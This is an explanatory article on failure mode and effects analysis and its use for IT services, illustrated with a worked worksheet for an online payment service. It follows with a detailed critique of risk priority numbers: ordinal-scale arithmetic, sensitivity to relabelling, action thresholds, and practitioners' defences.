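# Failure mode and effects analysis for IT and AI systems, and the limits of risk priority numbers

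## What an FMEA is and how one is carried out

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out in advance how the parts of a system can fail, what each failure would cause, and which failures need attention first. A team goes through the system part by part, or function by function, and fills in a worksheet with one row for each way of failing. This should produce a long table and a shorter list of changes to make. The method originated in American military and aerospace engineering. The car industry adopted it for both design and manufacturing, and people now also use it for hospital procedures, software and IT services.

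### The basic terms

A *failure mode* is a way in which a part or step does not do what it should. This definition can be applied only once somebody has written down what the part or step should do. The second edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 60812, *Analysis techniques for system reliability* (2006), defines a failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function. In *Extension to Chapter 3. FMECA*, teaching slides from the Norwegian university NTNU, Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. A valve that takes 16 seconds has failed, even though it closes. They also describe a pump that must deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute and has four failure modes: no output, too little output, too much output, and output that fluctuates too much.

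An *effect* is the consequence of a failure mode for the next level up and for the people who depend on the system. The US military standard MIL-STD-1629A, *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (Department of Defense, 1980), distinguishes effects on the item itself, on the level above it, and on the whole system. A *cause* is what brings a failure mode about. A *control* is a measure that prevents a failure, detects it or limits its effect. Examples include alarms, spare servers and having a second engineer read every change.

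Whether something counts as a cause, a failure mode or an effect depends on the level of the system the team is analysing. Suppose a disk fills up at an online payment service that charges customers' cards for web shops.

| Level | Cause | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | The job that deletes old logs has stopped | The disk has no free space | The database cannot write |
| Database | The disk has no free space | The database cannot write | The service cannot record charges |
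| Payment service | The database cannot write | The service cannot record charges | Shops cannot sell |

Whether a problem counts as a failure mode or a cause depends on the level of the system being analysed, so a row in an FMEA makes sense only once the team has chosen that level. A full disk is a failure mode in an analysis of the disks, but in an analysis of the database it is a cause, and the failure mode is that the database cannot write. IEC says that the effect of a failure at one level may become the cause of a failure mode at the next level up.

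A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, whether or not any part has failed. Suppose a payment service resends a charge if the bank has not answered within ten seconds, and the bank promises an answer within fifteen. If the bank answers after twelve, the customer pays twice, even though both programs met their specifications. The hazard is having two live requests for one purchase. A team that asked only how each program could break would have no row for it in its FMEA table. FMEA starts from failures, and the Department of Defense's list of definitions for it has no separate entry for "hazard".

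### Where the method comes from

Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that authors disagree about when FMEA was invented and by which organisation. Some say Ford invented it in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using FMEAs before then. *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide from the Reliability Analysis Center, which the Department of Defense sponsored, names NASA as the inventor. The foreword to *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001), from SAE, the American society of automotive and aerospace engineers, dates the first formal methods to the early 1960s.

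The earliest precise date is 9 November 1949, which Lundteigen and Rausand give for the US military procedure MIL-P-1629. Barsalou also counts his 75 years from 1949. NASA opened in 1958, so it cannot have invented the method if the 1949 date is right. It was an early and heavy user, and had its own procedure for the Apollo programme in 1966. The early 1960s are easier to reconcile with 1949 if they mark when aerospace firms began to do such analyses routinely.

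Even in the armed forces, the method took decades to settle. Potts (1977), in *A Study of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a master's thesis by an Air Force captain, found that every major Air Force procurement had to include an FMEA, but almost no one had written down how to do one. He searched the abstracts of more than 600 articles and papers and found only one article on the basic concepts of constructing an FMEA. Contractors followed their own in-house practices. He also reported that no military standard explained the method, but he was mistaken, or at least poorly informed by his sources. MIL-STD-1629, a Navy standard for ships, had been in force since November 1974 but had evidently not reached the Air Force.

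MIL-STD-1629A replaced that ship standard, and an aeronautical one from 1977, on 24 November 1980. In 1993 the Reliability Analysis Center called the standard's procedures the most widely accepted in military and commercial industry. In June 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry told his department to rely more on commercial standards, and it withdrew MIL-STD-1629A in August 1998. SAE had set up a subcommittee to update the standard, and the subcommittee published a replacement in July 2001.

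Civilian standards predate that replacement. SAE published a failure analysis procedure for aerospace in 1967. Ford issued an instruction manual in 1988 that covered both the design of a car and the process of building it. With input from the other large American carmakers and their suppliers, the manual grew into SAE's car standard, J1739, in 1994. American and German industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook in 2019, which IBM's *What is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)?* treats as the current reference. IEC first published its general standard in 1985 and added failure ranking and the car industry's methods in the 2006 edition.

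### Forward from one failure, backward from an accident

In an FMEA, the analyst assumes that one thing has failed and reasons forward to the effects, first on the item, then on the level above, and then on the whole system. Potts contrasts this with ordinary reliability analysis, which estimates how likely a system is to keep working.

Under the Department of Defense's procedure, the analyst traces the effects of each failure as if it were the only one in the system. This limits the work, since a system with 200 failure modes needs 200 rows but has 19,900 possible pairs. However, if a failure would go unnoticed, the analyst must add a second one and check whether the two together would be catastrophic or critical. For a backup or safety device, the analyst must also assume the conditions in which the device is needed, since a broken fire extinguisher does harm only if there is a fire.

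According to IEC, an FMEA treats each failure mode as independent, which makes it unsuitable for failures that depend on one another or that do damage only in a certain sequence. For those cases, IEC refers analysts to other methods, including fault tree analysis.

A fault tree works backward from one accident, called the top event. The analyst asks what would have to be true for that event to happen, adds each answer to the tree below it, and repeats the question for each answer until the branches end in basic events that need no further explanation. Most junctions in the tree are either AND gates, which require all the events below them to occur together, or OR gates, for which any one event is enough.

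Suppose the top event for the payment service is the permanent loss of its payment records. This happens only if the main database is destroyed and nobody can restore the backup, so those two events sit below an AND gate. A hardware fault, an attacker or an operator's mistaken command could each destroy the database, so these causes sit below an OR gate under that event. The analyst can then add probabilities to the tree. If, to use invented figures, the database has a 1 in 100 chance of being destroyed in a given year and the backup would prove useless in 1 case out of 5, the chance of losing the records that year is 1 in 500. Under an OR gate, the probabilities roughly add as long as they are small. Multiplying them under an AND gate is safe only if the events are independent. If an attacker could wipe the database and the backups in the same night, the 1 in 500 estimate would be far too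 low.

An FMEA works forward from failures to their effects, while a fault tree works backward from an accident to its causes. A *single failure point* is an item whose failure brings down the system because there is no spare or workaround. An FMEA is good at finding these because each appears in the worksheet as a row in which one failure leads directly to the worst effect. A fault tree also finds pairs and triples of failures that together cause an accident, but only for accidents that somebody thought to put at the top of the tree. The Reliability Analysis Center lists data for fault trees among the outputs of this kind of forward analysis, whose worksheet rows become basic events in the tree.

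Some manuals use the term "top-down" FMEA, which refers to the order in which the team works through the levels of the system. In the bottom-up or hardware approach, the team starts with individual components and works upward. In the top-down or functional approach, it starts with the main functions of the whole system, usually because the design has no component list yet. Lundteigen and Rausand note that an analysis that starts at the top will not necessarily be complete. In both approaches, the team reasons from a failure to its effects on every row, so a top-down FMEA is different from a fault tree.

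### Design, process and software FMEA, and FMECA

A *design FMEA* covers the ways a product could fail because of its design, while a *process FMEA* covers what could go wrong in making, maintaining or operating it. For a car brake, a hose too weak for the pressure belongs in the design FMEA, and a worker fitting a sound hose the wrong way round belongs in the process FMEA. The distinction matters for human error because, according to IEC, a hardware FMEA normally leaves out people and what they do with the equipment, while a process FMEA normally includes their actions. Barsalou found that the earliest FMEAs resembled today's design FMEAs, although process FMEAs now seem to get the most emphasis.

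A *software FMEA* applies the same questions to the structure and logic of programs. It came later than the other kinds. The Department of Defense explicitly excluded software from MIL-STD-1629A, whereas the practice that SAE published in 2001 has parts on software, hardware and processes. Programs do not wear out, so the catalogues of failure modes used for valves and resistors are of little help. An IT service needs a mixture of all three kinds because it consists of machines, programs and the daily work of the people who run them.

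FMECA is an FMEA with an added criticality analysis, which ranks failures by severity and probability. Under the Department of Defense's definition, an FMEA already classifies each failure mode by severity, and the criticality analysis adds how often it occurs. Lundteigen and Rausand report that people often use FMEA as a synonym for FMECA, so a reader may need to check the worksheet's columns to find out which analysis a team did.

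### From the boundary to the controls

The Department of Defense lists eight steps for an FMEA, and the 2019 car industry handbook has seven, according to IBM's summary. The tasks are much the same, and they begin with setting the boundary of what will be analysed.

The team **sets the boundary** of the analysis by deciding which parts belong to it and writing down what it has left out. IEC insists on the written exclusions because people otherwise forget that the missing parts exist. For the payment service, the banks and card networks would be outside the boundary because the company cannot redesign them. The connections to them would be inside, because Lundteigen and Rausand want the analysis to include every interface that crosses the boundary. The team also defines what will count as a failure, using figures where it can. For example, "fewer than 99 of 100 charges finish within three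 seconds" leaves less room for argument than "the service is slow".

The boundary also limits how far down into the system the analysis goes. Lundteigen and Rausand advise starting as high in the system as possible and going into detail only where a failure would have unacceptable consequences. Starting with the smallest components gives a complete analysis but may waste a great deal of money. IEC bases the level of detail on experience, so a mature design with a good record needs less detail than a new one.

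The team **lists the functions** of each part in every mode in which it runs. An aeroplane taxis, takes off, climbs, cruises and lands, and a part may matter in one phase and be idle in the rest. Standby functions are easy to overlook. Lundteigen and Rausand mention a standby pump that would not start when needed, a fault that stays hidden while the pump is idle. A backup can also have a hidden fault. If the payment team writes only "copies the database every night" as the function, the analysis will cover copies that do not happen, but nobody will ask whether the copies are usable unless the team also writes "restores the data after a loss".

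**List the failure modes.** Here the team turns each function round and asks in what ways it could go unfulfilled. The Department of Defense supplies a checklist for the purpose, and it transfers to a payment service with hardly any change:

- *Operation too early*: the service charges the card before the shop has confirmed the order.
- *No operation when it is due*: the customer presses the button and no charge goes out.
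- *Intermittent operation*: one charge in twenty fails, with no visible pattern.
- *No stop when it is due*: a monthly subscription goes on after the customer has cancelled.
- *Loss of output during operation*: the charge goes through and the confirmation never arrives.
- *Degraded output*: the charge goes through with the wrong shop name on the statement.

The military list ends with a catch-all category for failures specific to the system being analyzed. The team has to identify these from its own knowledge, because no checklist can supply them.

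For each failure mode, the team **traces the effects** upward through the system, because the local effect alone can make a serious failure look minor. They usually use a block diagram that shows which part feeds which. If an engineer sends out a settings file with a wrong network address, the local effect is that one program cannot reach the database. At the next level, the region stops taking payments. At the top level, if the same file went to every region, no shop can sell anything.

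The team also identifies the causes of each failure mode. One failure mode can have several independent causes, and the Department of Defense wants teams to list all the probable ones, including those one level further down. IBM says teams should describe causes as concretely as they can. For example, "the release tool sends a new file to all regions without asking for confirmation" describes something a programmer could change quickly, while "human error" doesn't identify anything to fix.

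The team **records the controls**, which are the measures already in place to detect the failure or limit its effect. The Department of Defense uses one column for how an operator would notice the failure and another for what it calls compensating provisions, which are spare equipment, alternative ways of operating, and actions by the crew. It also asks what the operator would see. The worst case is a sign that looks normal when something has broken, as when a backup program reports success every morning but the file is unreadable. Such a row falls under the exception to the single-failure rule. Because nobody would notice the first failure, the analyst has to assume a second, the loss of the database, to work out the effect of the first.

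The quality of an FMEA depends partly on who carries it out and when. IEC recommends a team broad enough to recognise different kinds of failure. Lundteigen and Rausand would have the design engineer start the work and people from testing, maintenance, manufacturing and safety review it. In the foreword to MIL-STD-1629A, the Department of Defense conceded that probably the greatest criticism of the method was its limited use in improving designs. It blamed late analyses and analysts who worked apart from the designers.

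### What the rating scales look like

Once the team has filled in the columns for failure mode, cause, effect and control, it rates each row. The most common scheme has three ratings. *Severity* (S) measures how bad the effect is, *occurrence* (O) how often the failure happens, and *detection* (D) how hard the failure is to notice in time. All three usually run from 1 to 10, and 10 is always the worst. The detection rating confuses newcomers because a high number means that the controls will probably miss the failure.

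Lundteigen and Rausand reproduce two scales from a 1992 guide by SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers. In shortened form they look like this:

| Severity | Effect on the customer | Detection | Chance that checks catch the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Major dissatisfaction; the system does not run, or breaks government rules | 10 | Very low or zero |
| 8–9 | High dissatisfaction; the system does not function | 8–9 | Low |
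| 6–7 | Dissatisfaction; part of the system performs worse | 5–7 | Moderate |
| 3–5 | Slight annoyance | 3–4 | High |
| 1–2 | The customer will probably not notice | 1–2 | Very high |

For occurrence they show a coarser scale of five classes: once in a thousand years or less, once in a hundred years, once in ten years, once a year, and once a month or more. The first four are each a factor of ten apart. They add that many teams use ten classes instead.

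The scales in these tables can be changed. The same slides include a health and safety severity scale on which a minor injury scores 7 to 9 and only a major injury or a death scores 10, whereas a 7 on the customer scale means an annoyed customer. For this reason, Lundteigen and Rausand warn that it is very difficult to share the numbers between companies or groups. The detection scale also needs adapting. SEMATECH wrote it for factory goods, where "in time" means before delivery. An online service is already in use, so the payment team would have to define "in time" as before customers feel the effect.

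Teams also differ on how pessimistic a severity rating should be. The Department of Defense rates severity by the worst potential consequence, while Lundteigen and Rausand use the worst realistic one. A leaking pipe could therefore be rated as a death under the first definition and as a puddle under the second.

MIL-STD-1629A has no ten-point ratings. Its four severity categories run from I (catastrophic), for a failure that may kill someone or destroy the weapon system, to IV (minor), for one that requires only an unscheduled repair. Where analysts have no failure rates, they sort failure modes by probability into five levels, from A (frequent) to E (extremely unlikely). The cut-offs are relative. A failure mode is "frequent" if it accounts for more than a fifth of the item's overall probability of failure, so an item that rarely fails can still have a frequent failure mode.

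### A worksheet for an online payment service

Four rows from the imaginary payment company illustrate a finished worksheet. The team uses the SEMATECH scales for severity and detection. For occurrence, it has agreed that 3 means about once in five years, 4 means about once in two years and 9 means every day. A *configuration* is the file that sets which addresses, limits and options a program uses. A *certificate* is a file that a web service uses to prove its identity to the programs that connect to it, and it has an expiry date.

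| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Control today | S | O | D | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backup cannot be restored | The backup program skips files that other programs hold open | If the main database is lost, the payment records are gone for good | A nightly message that the backup has finished | 9 | 3 | 9 | Restore a backup on a spare machine every week and compare the totals |
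| A faulty configuration goes to all regions at once | An engineer mistypes an address, and the release tool has no stages | No shop can take payments until engineers put the old file back | A second engineer reads the change; a program checks its format | 9 | 4 | 5 | Release to one region first and stop if payments drop there |
| A certificate expires | The automatic renewal has stopped working | Shops' systems refuse to connect, and payments stop | A daily alarm from 30 days before expiry | 8 | 4 | 2 | Test the renewal program every month, well before any certificate needs it |
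| Receipts show wrongly rounded amounts | One program rounds each item, another rounds the total | The receipt differs from the charge by a cent, and a few customers write in | None before release | 3 | 9 | 9 | Print the total from the payment record |

The ratings follow from the other columns, so a reader can check them. The certificate gets a 2 for detection because thirty daily alarms are hard to miss. The faulty configuration gets a 5 because a colleague who reads the change will catch some mistyped addresses but miss others, and the format check will catch none because they are all correctly formatted. The rounding error happens every day, and nobody in the company notices it.

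The rounding error is rated 3 for severity on the assumption that the customer's card is charged the right amount and only the printed line is wrong. If the tax office refused such receipts, the company would be breaking government rules, and the rating on the same scale would rise to 10 even though the software had not changed. The backup problem and the faulty configuration are both rated 9, although the company would permanently lose its records in the first case and only an hour or two of trade in the second. The scale is built around customer dissatisfaction, so it leaves little room to distinguish between these losses.

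The backup row also rates severity for two failures together, a bad backup and a lost database, but its occurrence rating of 3 covers only the bad backup. The worksheet has no column for the chance that the database is lost while the bad backup is still undetected. A careful team would note this next to the row or draw a fault tree.

### Choosing actions and rating again

The team then decides which failure modes to address first. Many versions of the method multiply the three ratings to get a *risk priority number* (RPN), S × O × D, which can range from 1 to 1,000. The RPN is a poor guide, for reasons that need a separate discussion. The Department of Defense used a simpler rule and gave first priority to eliminating all catastrophic and critical failure modes.

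Lundteigen and Rausand list five kinds of action: changes to the design, built-in safety features, safety devices, warning devices, and procedures or training. Actions further down the list generally depend more on a person doing the right thing at the right moment. For the second row of the worksheet, a rule that engineers must double-check addresses would be the cheapest action, but also the least likely to work when they are tired. A release tool that blocks a new file from going to more than one region at a time doesn't depend on their alertness.

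Each recommendation needs an owner and a response. Under MIL-STD-1629A, the Department of Defense allowed two responses, carrying out the action or documenting the reasons for not doing so. If a catastrophic or critical failure mode stayed in the design, those reasons had to cover the design features that made it rare, the tests and inspections that would reveal it, and the history of similar designs.

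After the change, the team rates the row again. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example in which severity falls from 7 to 5 and detection from 5 to 4, while occurrence stays at 8. It helps to ask which of the three ratings each action can change. A weekly trial restore would lower the payment service's detection rating for the backup row from 9 to perhaps 2, but severity would stay at 9 because losing the records would be just as bad. Staged releases lower severity, because a bad file stops one region instead of all of them, but not occurrence, because engineers will mistype addresses as often as before. A team that lowers all three ratings after one modest fix is probably no longer checking them against its own definitions.

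New ratings are predictions until someone tests the change. If the trial restore has been planned but not run, the detection rating is still 9.

IEC calls for teams to update the worksheet whenever the design changes. It also lets them save a great deal of work by reusing an old analysis for a new version of a product, provided they make sure that the old part is used in the same way and under the same stresses as before. A payment program that ran well for ten shops and now serves a thousand is under different stress, so its old worksheet rows may no longer be valid.

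## How the risk priority number is calculated and where it misleads

A team that uses the risk priority number (RPN) sorts its worksheet by S × O × D and starts work at the top. For the four rows of the payment service, the result is:

| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backup cannot be restored | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| Receipts show wrongly rounded amounts | 3 | 9 | 9 | 243 |
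| A faulty configuration goes to all regions at once | 9 | 4 | 5 | 180 |
| A certificate expires | 8 | 4 | 2 | 64 |

This ranking is hard to defend because it gives a one-cent discrepancy on a receipt the same priority as the permanent loss of the payment records, and a higher priority than a mistake that stops every shop from taking payments.

The team rated the faults and multiplied the ratings correctly. The top two rows contain the same three numbers, 3, 9 and 9, and a product is the same in any order, so a trivial fault that happens daily scores as much as a disaster that happens once in five years. Flaig (2015) gives a starker example in *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, where severity, occurrence and detection ratings of (10, 1, 9) and (1, 10, 9) both give 90.

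### What kind of numbers the ratings are

Whether it makes sense to multiply two numbers depends on what they measure. On an *ordinal scale*, the numbers give only an order. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) gives the example of a doctor who scores a patient's improvement from 1 (none) to 5 (complete cure). A 4 is better than a 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as good, or that the step from 1 to 3 is as large as the step from 2 to 4.

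On an *interval scale*, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the difference between 10° and 20° equals the difference between 20° and 30°, but 20° is not twice as warm as 10°, since the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50° and 68°. A *ratio scale*, such as length, money or failures per year, also has a true zero, so ten failures a year are twice as many as five.

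*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) explains which arithmetic each kind of scale permits. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) defines the same three kinds by how their values can be relabelled without losing information.

| Scale | What the numbers mean | Harmless relabellings | Arithmetic that makes sense |
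|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any that keep the order | Greater, equal, less |
| Interval | Order and distance | Multiply by a positive number and add a constant (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | Also adding and subtracting |
| Ratio | Order, distance and a true zero | Multiply by a positive number (grams to pounds) | Also multiplying and dividing |

The three FMEA ratings are ordinal. On the payment team's severity scale, a 4 means a slightly annoyed customer and an 8 means a system that does not function, but nobody has worked out how much worse the second is. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) traces this problem to the way people build FMEA severity scales, which combine four different kinds of effect: annoyances, the loss of secondary functions, the loss of primary functions and failures of safety. These effects have an obvious order but no common unit.

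Each level of the occurrence rating usually stands for a frequency, but the steps between levels are uneven. On a rating card from Quality-One, a consultancy that teaches FMEA, a 5 means 2 failures per thousand items and a 10 means 100 or more, so the frequency rises at least fiftyfold while the rating doubles.

Multiplying occurrence and detection ratings can rank failures differently from multiplying the probabilities those ratings represent. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026), a study of checks in proton therapy for cancer, reproduces a scale from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine that gives percentages for both ratings. On that scale, an occurrence rating of 9 means a failure in up to 5% of cases, and a detection rating of 2 means that 0.2% of failures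 go undetected. The ratings multiply to 18, and the percentages, using the upper end of the occurrence band, multiply to one undetected failure in 10,000 cases. An occurrence rating of 5 means a failure in up to 0.2% of cases, and a detection rating of 4 means that 1% of failures go undetected. These ratings multiply to 20, but the percentages multiply to only one undetected failure in 50,000 cases.

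So if the two failures are equally severe, a team that sorts by RPN will prioritize the one that occurs undetected a fifth as often as the other. Emert and colleagues describe both scales as strongly non-linear, but they kept the multiplication for continuity with existing practice.

### The same failures under different labels

If a rating scale only puts its levels in order, the team could give those levels different numbers in the same order without changing what it knows about the failures. The ranking of the failures should therefore not depend on which numbers the team chose, but the RPN ranking does.

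Suppose the payment team renumbers its detection scale so that the old 9 becomes a 6, while 2 and 5 stay the same. The old levels 6, 7 and 8 can become 5.25, 5.5 and 5.75, which keeps the levels in the same order. The description of each level doesn't change, so the old 9 still means that the checks will very probably miss the failure.

| Failure mode | Old ratings | Old RPN | New ratings | New RPN |
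|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backup cannot be restored | 9, 3, 9 | 243 | 9, 3, 6 | 162 |
| Receipts show wrongly rounded amounts | 3, 9, 9 | 243 | 3, 9, 6 | 162 |
| A faulty configuration goes to all regions at once | 9, 4, 5 | 180 | 9, 4, 5 | 180 |
| A certificate expires | 8, 4, 2 | 64 | 8, 4, 2 | 64 |

The faulty configuration has moved from third place to first, although nobody has learned anything new about backups, receipts or configuration files. The old order therefore depended on the labels somebody chose when drawing up the scale, probably without this worksheet in mind.

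Whole numbers are more convenient labels than fractions, but consecutive whole numbers imply equal steps, and the steps on the rating card above are far from equal. A team that wanted its labels to follow the frequencies would have to give up consecutive whole numbers.

If one failure is rated at least as high as another on all three scales, and higher on at least one, its RPN stays higher under any renumbering that keeps the ratings in the same order. Any other ranking can change. For example, if one failure is worse on severity and the other on detection, the team can give the first the higher RPN by widening the gaps between the upper severity ratings, or the second by widening the gaps between detection ratings.

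The four rows make six pairs, and this rule determines the order in only one of them. The faulty configuration ranks above the expired certificate because it has the same occurrence rating and higher severity and detection ratings. In each of the other five pairs, each failure has a higher rating than the other on at least one scale. For example, the backup has a higher detection rating than the faulty configuration but a lower occurrence rating. Which failure ranks higher in these five pairs depends on the labels.

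A more sophisticated formula does not solve the problem. Marichal and Mesiar show that if a ranking must stay the same however each ordinal scale is separately relabelled, any continuous formula either depends on just one of the ratings or gives every failure the same score. This rules out the product, the sum, the weighted average and every other continuous formula that combines severity, occurrence and detection. A team can still sort by severity first and use the other ratings to break ties, as in the SOD code, because this only compares ratings, without calculating anything from them.

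### A thousand combinations and 120 values

The best-known criticisms of the RPN come from counting. Bowles set them out in a 2003 conference paper. In the journal version, *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005), he called the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". Shebl and colleagues describe his four objections with figures, and Wheeler made many of the same calculations.

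The first objection is that most values on the scale cannot occur. Three ratings from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways, but their products take only 120 different values, so 88% of the range from 1 to 1,000 is empty. No multiple of 11 can occur, for instance, since no rating has 11 as a factor. The highest possible values are 1,000, 900, 810, 800, 729 and 720. Changing one rating by one point can move the product by 100, from 1,000 to 900, or by only 1, from 2 to 1, so a reader learns very little from seeing that two failures are 100 points apart.

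The second objection is that very different failures get the same number. The values 60, 72 and 120 each cover 24 combinations. Wheeler examines 360, which covers 15 combinations and exceeds the scores of 862 of the 1,000, though it sounds like a middling score. Using the car industry's own rating criteria, he describes the two combinations at opposite ends of his list. One, rated (10, 9, 4), is a dangerous failure that strikes without warning in about one vehicle in three, with a moderately high chance that engineers catch it before production. The other, rated (4, 9, 10), is a fit-and-finish flaw, also in one vehicle in three, that nobody can detect at the design stage.

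Bowles's third objection is that the same small change in a rating can have very different effects on the RPN. The ratings (3, 8, 8) and (8, 3, 8) both give 192, but one more point of severity raises the first to 256 and the second to 216, because it adds the product of the other two ratings. His fourth objection is that comparing RPNs requires knowing what a reduction on one scale is worth on another. The formula simply assumes a fixed trade-off, in which halving the detection rating always offsets doubling the severity rating, whether severity rises from 1 to 2 or from 5 to 10.

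These objections are not equally strong. Gaps and ties do not always matter, since any method that sorts 1,000 combinations into fewer groups will produce them, and a tie is harmless if the tied failures are equally urgent. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers in Failure Modes, Effects* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) examines a version in which the analyst adds the ratings instead of multiplying them. This version has no gaps, but it has only 28 values, and a single value can cover as many as 75 combinations. It produces many more ties than the RPN, although adding is the sounder operation under some conditions, described below.

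The unevenness isn't always a fault either. If severity were a sum of money and the other two factors were true probabilities, an extra dollar of loss should count for more when the failure is more likely. The third objection holds because a point of severity has no fixed size, so neither 64 nor 24 corresponds to any amount of extra harm. The third and fourth objections are both forms of the objection about ordinal scales.

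One of Wheeler's clients found ten rating levels too fine and switched to four, labelled 1, 3, 6 and 9. That left 64 combinations of ratings and 16 possible products, from 1 to 729. Wheeler concluded that rankings cannot be multiplied, however many levels the scale has.

Wheeler's count gives all 1,000 combinations equal weight, but they don't occur equally often on real worksheets. A reader who commented on the article said that teams avoid very low and very high ratings, so in his experience most scores fall between about a twentieth and a third of the way up the range. An RPN of 360 may therefore stand out more on a real worksheet than in Wheeler's chart. If scores do cluster this way, teams have to choose between similar scores more often, and the labels matter most in those choices.

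### Acting only above a fixed number

Some teams set an RPN threshold, often 100, and look for remedies only for failures that reach it.

In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, Bry, Tran and colleagues (2026) calculated risk priority numbers (RPNs) for 38 failure modes in a camera system that tracks a patient's skin to check the patient's position during radiotherapy. The RPNs ranged from 4 to 210, and the team worked out countermeasures for the nine failure modes that reached 100. They call 100 a practical threshold that kept the number of failures manageable.

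The ninth was the import of the wrong reference surface for a patient. Its average ratings were 8 for severity, 2.5 for occurrence and 5 for detection, which give an RPN of exactly 100, just enough to get countermeasures. Half a point less on any of the three would have taken it off the list, although its severity was the joint highest of the nine. The two physicists who scored it gave it RPNs that were 65 apart.

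Risk priority numbers run to 1,000, but just over half of the possible combinations of ratings (513 of 1,000) reach a threshold of 100. Of the 100 combinations with a severity of 10, 23 fall below the threshold. One of these is (10, 1, 9), a failure with the worst possible effect that happens very rarely and that the checks would probably miss. It scores 90, while a middling failure rated (5, 5, 4) scores 100 and reaches the threshold.

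The threshold also gives people a reason to choose ratings with the resulting RPN in mind. Suppose the payment company acts only on RPNs of 150 or above. The faulty configuration scores 180, so the company has to build a release tool that sends new files to one region at a time. If somebody convinces the team that the second engineer is careful, the detection rating drops from 5 to 4 and the RPN drops to 144. The company no longer has to build the tool, even though the risk hasn't changed. This can happen without anyone lying, because the difference between a 4 and a 5 is vague enough for an honest person to be talked into either.

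Hayes, Cohen and Ferguson (2014) warn in *Risk Priority Number*, a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that people negotiate a defect's severity rating until it matches the importance they already see in the defect. They offer the RPN as a better basis for discussion. It may be better than severity alone in some respects, but a team with an RPN threshold has three ratings to negotiate instead of one. This argument rests on incentives and doesn't show how often teams negotiate their ratings.

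Car industry manuals have long advised against thresholds. The foreword to AIAG's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008), the manual for suppliers to Chrysler, Ford and General Motors, says that thresholds are not recommended and suggests that teams not use the RPN as their main way of assessing risk. A year later SAE revised its car standard, citing among its reasons the need for "a change in thinking" about the number. Quality-One tells users of its card that no RPN requires a team to act or excuses it from acting. Even so, eighteen years after the AIAG manual appeared, the radiotherapy team was using a threshold of 100.

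### The case for keeping it

Practitioners know most of this, and many keep the RPN anyway. They usually argue that critics take the number too seriously. In the comments under Wheeler's article, one reader called the RPN an aid to engineering judgment, not a substitute for it. He added that, according to FMEA textbooks, any failure with a high severity rating needs attention even if the other two ratings are very low, especially where lives are at risk. A reader of Flaig's article similarly said that safety failures get a 10 for severity and the team must act on them, regardless of what else is in the row.

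This is a sensible rule, and it corrects part of the ranking. At the payment company, reviewing everything with a severity of 9 or 10 would cover both the bad backup and the faulty configuration. The RPN would then rank only the remaining two rows, and it would put the rounding error, at 243, far ahead of the expired certificate, at 64, even though the expired certificate would stop all payments. With a threshold of 100, the team would fix the rounding error and leave the certificate as it is. That might be the right decision, given thirty days of alarms before the expiry date, but the team would have reached it because of how its scales are labelled.

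The rule also has to exist in practice. Bry and colleagues describe a selection by RPN alone, with no separate rule for severe failures.

Another of Wheeler's readers uses the RPN more carefully. His product development teams sort failures into three classes by severity (9 to 10, 4 to 8 and 1 to 3) and use the RPN only within each class. For the payment service, this gives the order backup, configuration, certificate, receipts, which most people would accept. But the RPN determines only whether the backup comes before the configuration error, and the order of those two flipped when the detection scale got new labels. The severity classes determine the rest. Wheeler replied that the reader was already taking the first step of the SOD code.

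Even when a team uses the risk priority number only to start a discussion, it affects that discussion, because people go through the list in order and are tired by the end of it. They can have the same discussion using the three ratings, which contain everything that went into the product and also show that one failure mode scoring 243 is a disaster and the other a nuisance.

The defenders have a stronger argument when they criticize the debate itself. One reader who liked Wheeler's article still thought that people argue too much about scoring and too little about whether the failure modes, causes and controls on the worksheet are well described. He is right that no scoring system can make up for a badly described row. This is a good reason to spend less effort on scoring, but hardly a reason to multiply the scores together.

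Ciani and colleagues defend the RPN on different grounds. They compared several replacement formulas, applied them to the heating and air conditioning of a railway vehicle, and found that none fixed every drawback without adding another. They concluded that the classical RPN is still suitable in many real cases. However, they judged the formulas largely by gaps, ties and the spread of values, and a formula can do well on all of these and still give a ranking that depends on the labels. Marichal and Mesiar's theorem implies that every formula they compared has this problem, because each one combines more than one rating. The comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that a team gains little by replacing one formula for ordinal ratings with another.

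The RPN can also be used to measure improvement. Emert and colleagues added up the RPNs of 44 failure modes in proton therapy, first without any patient-specific check of the treatment and then with each of three kinds of check. The total fell by 40.3% with checks based on the machine's log files, by 34.7% with direct measurements of the radiation and by 8.5% with a second, independent calculation of the dose. Emert and colleagues describe these figures as expert scores rather than calibrated probabilities, and their appendix on the method's limits covers arithmetic on ordinal scales and distorted priorities.

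Percentages of this kind also depend on the labels. If the payment team starts test-restoring its backups weekly and the detection rating falls from 9 to 2, the RPN of that row drops by 78%, from 243 to 54. Under the relabelled scale, the same change reduces it by 67%, from 162 to 54. In the proton therapy study, moderate changes to the scales would probably not close the wide gap between 8.5% and the other two results. The gap between 34.7% and 40.3% is much narrower and is not a good reason to choose between log files and measurements. The study recommends combining the methods.

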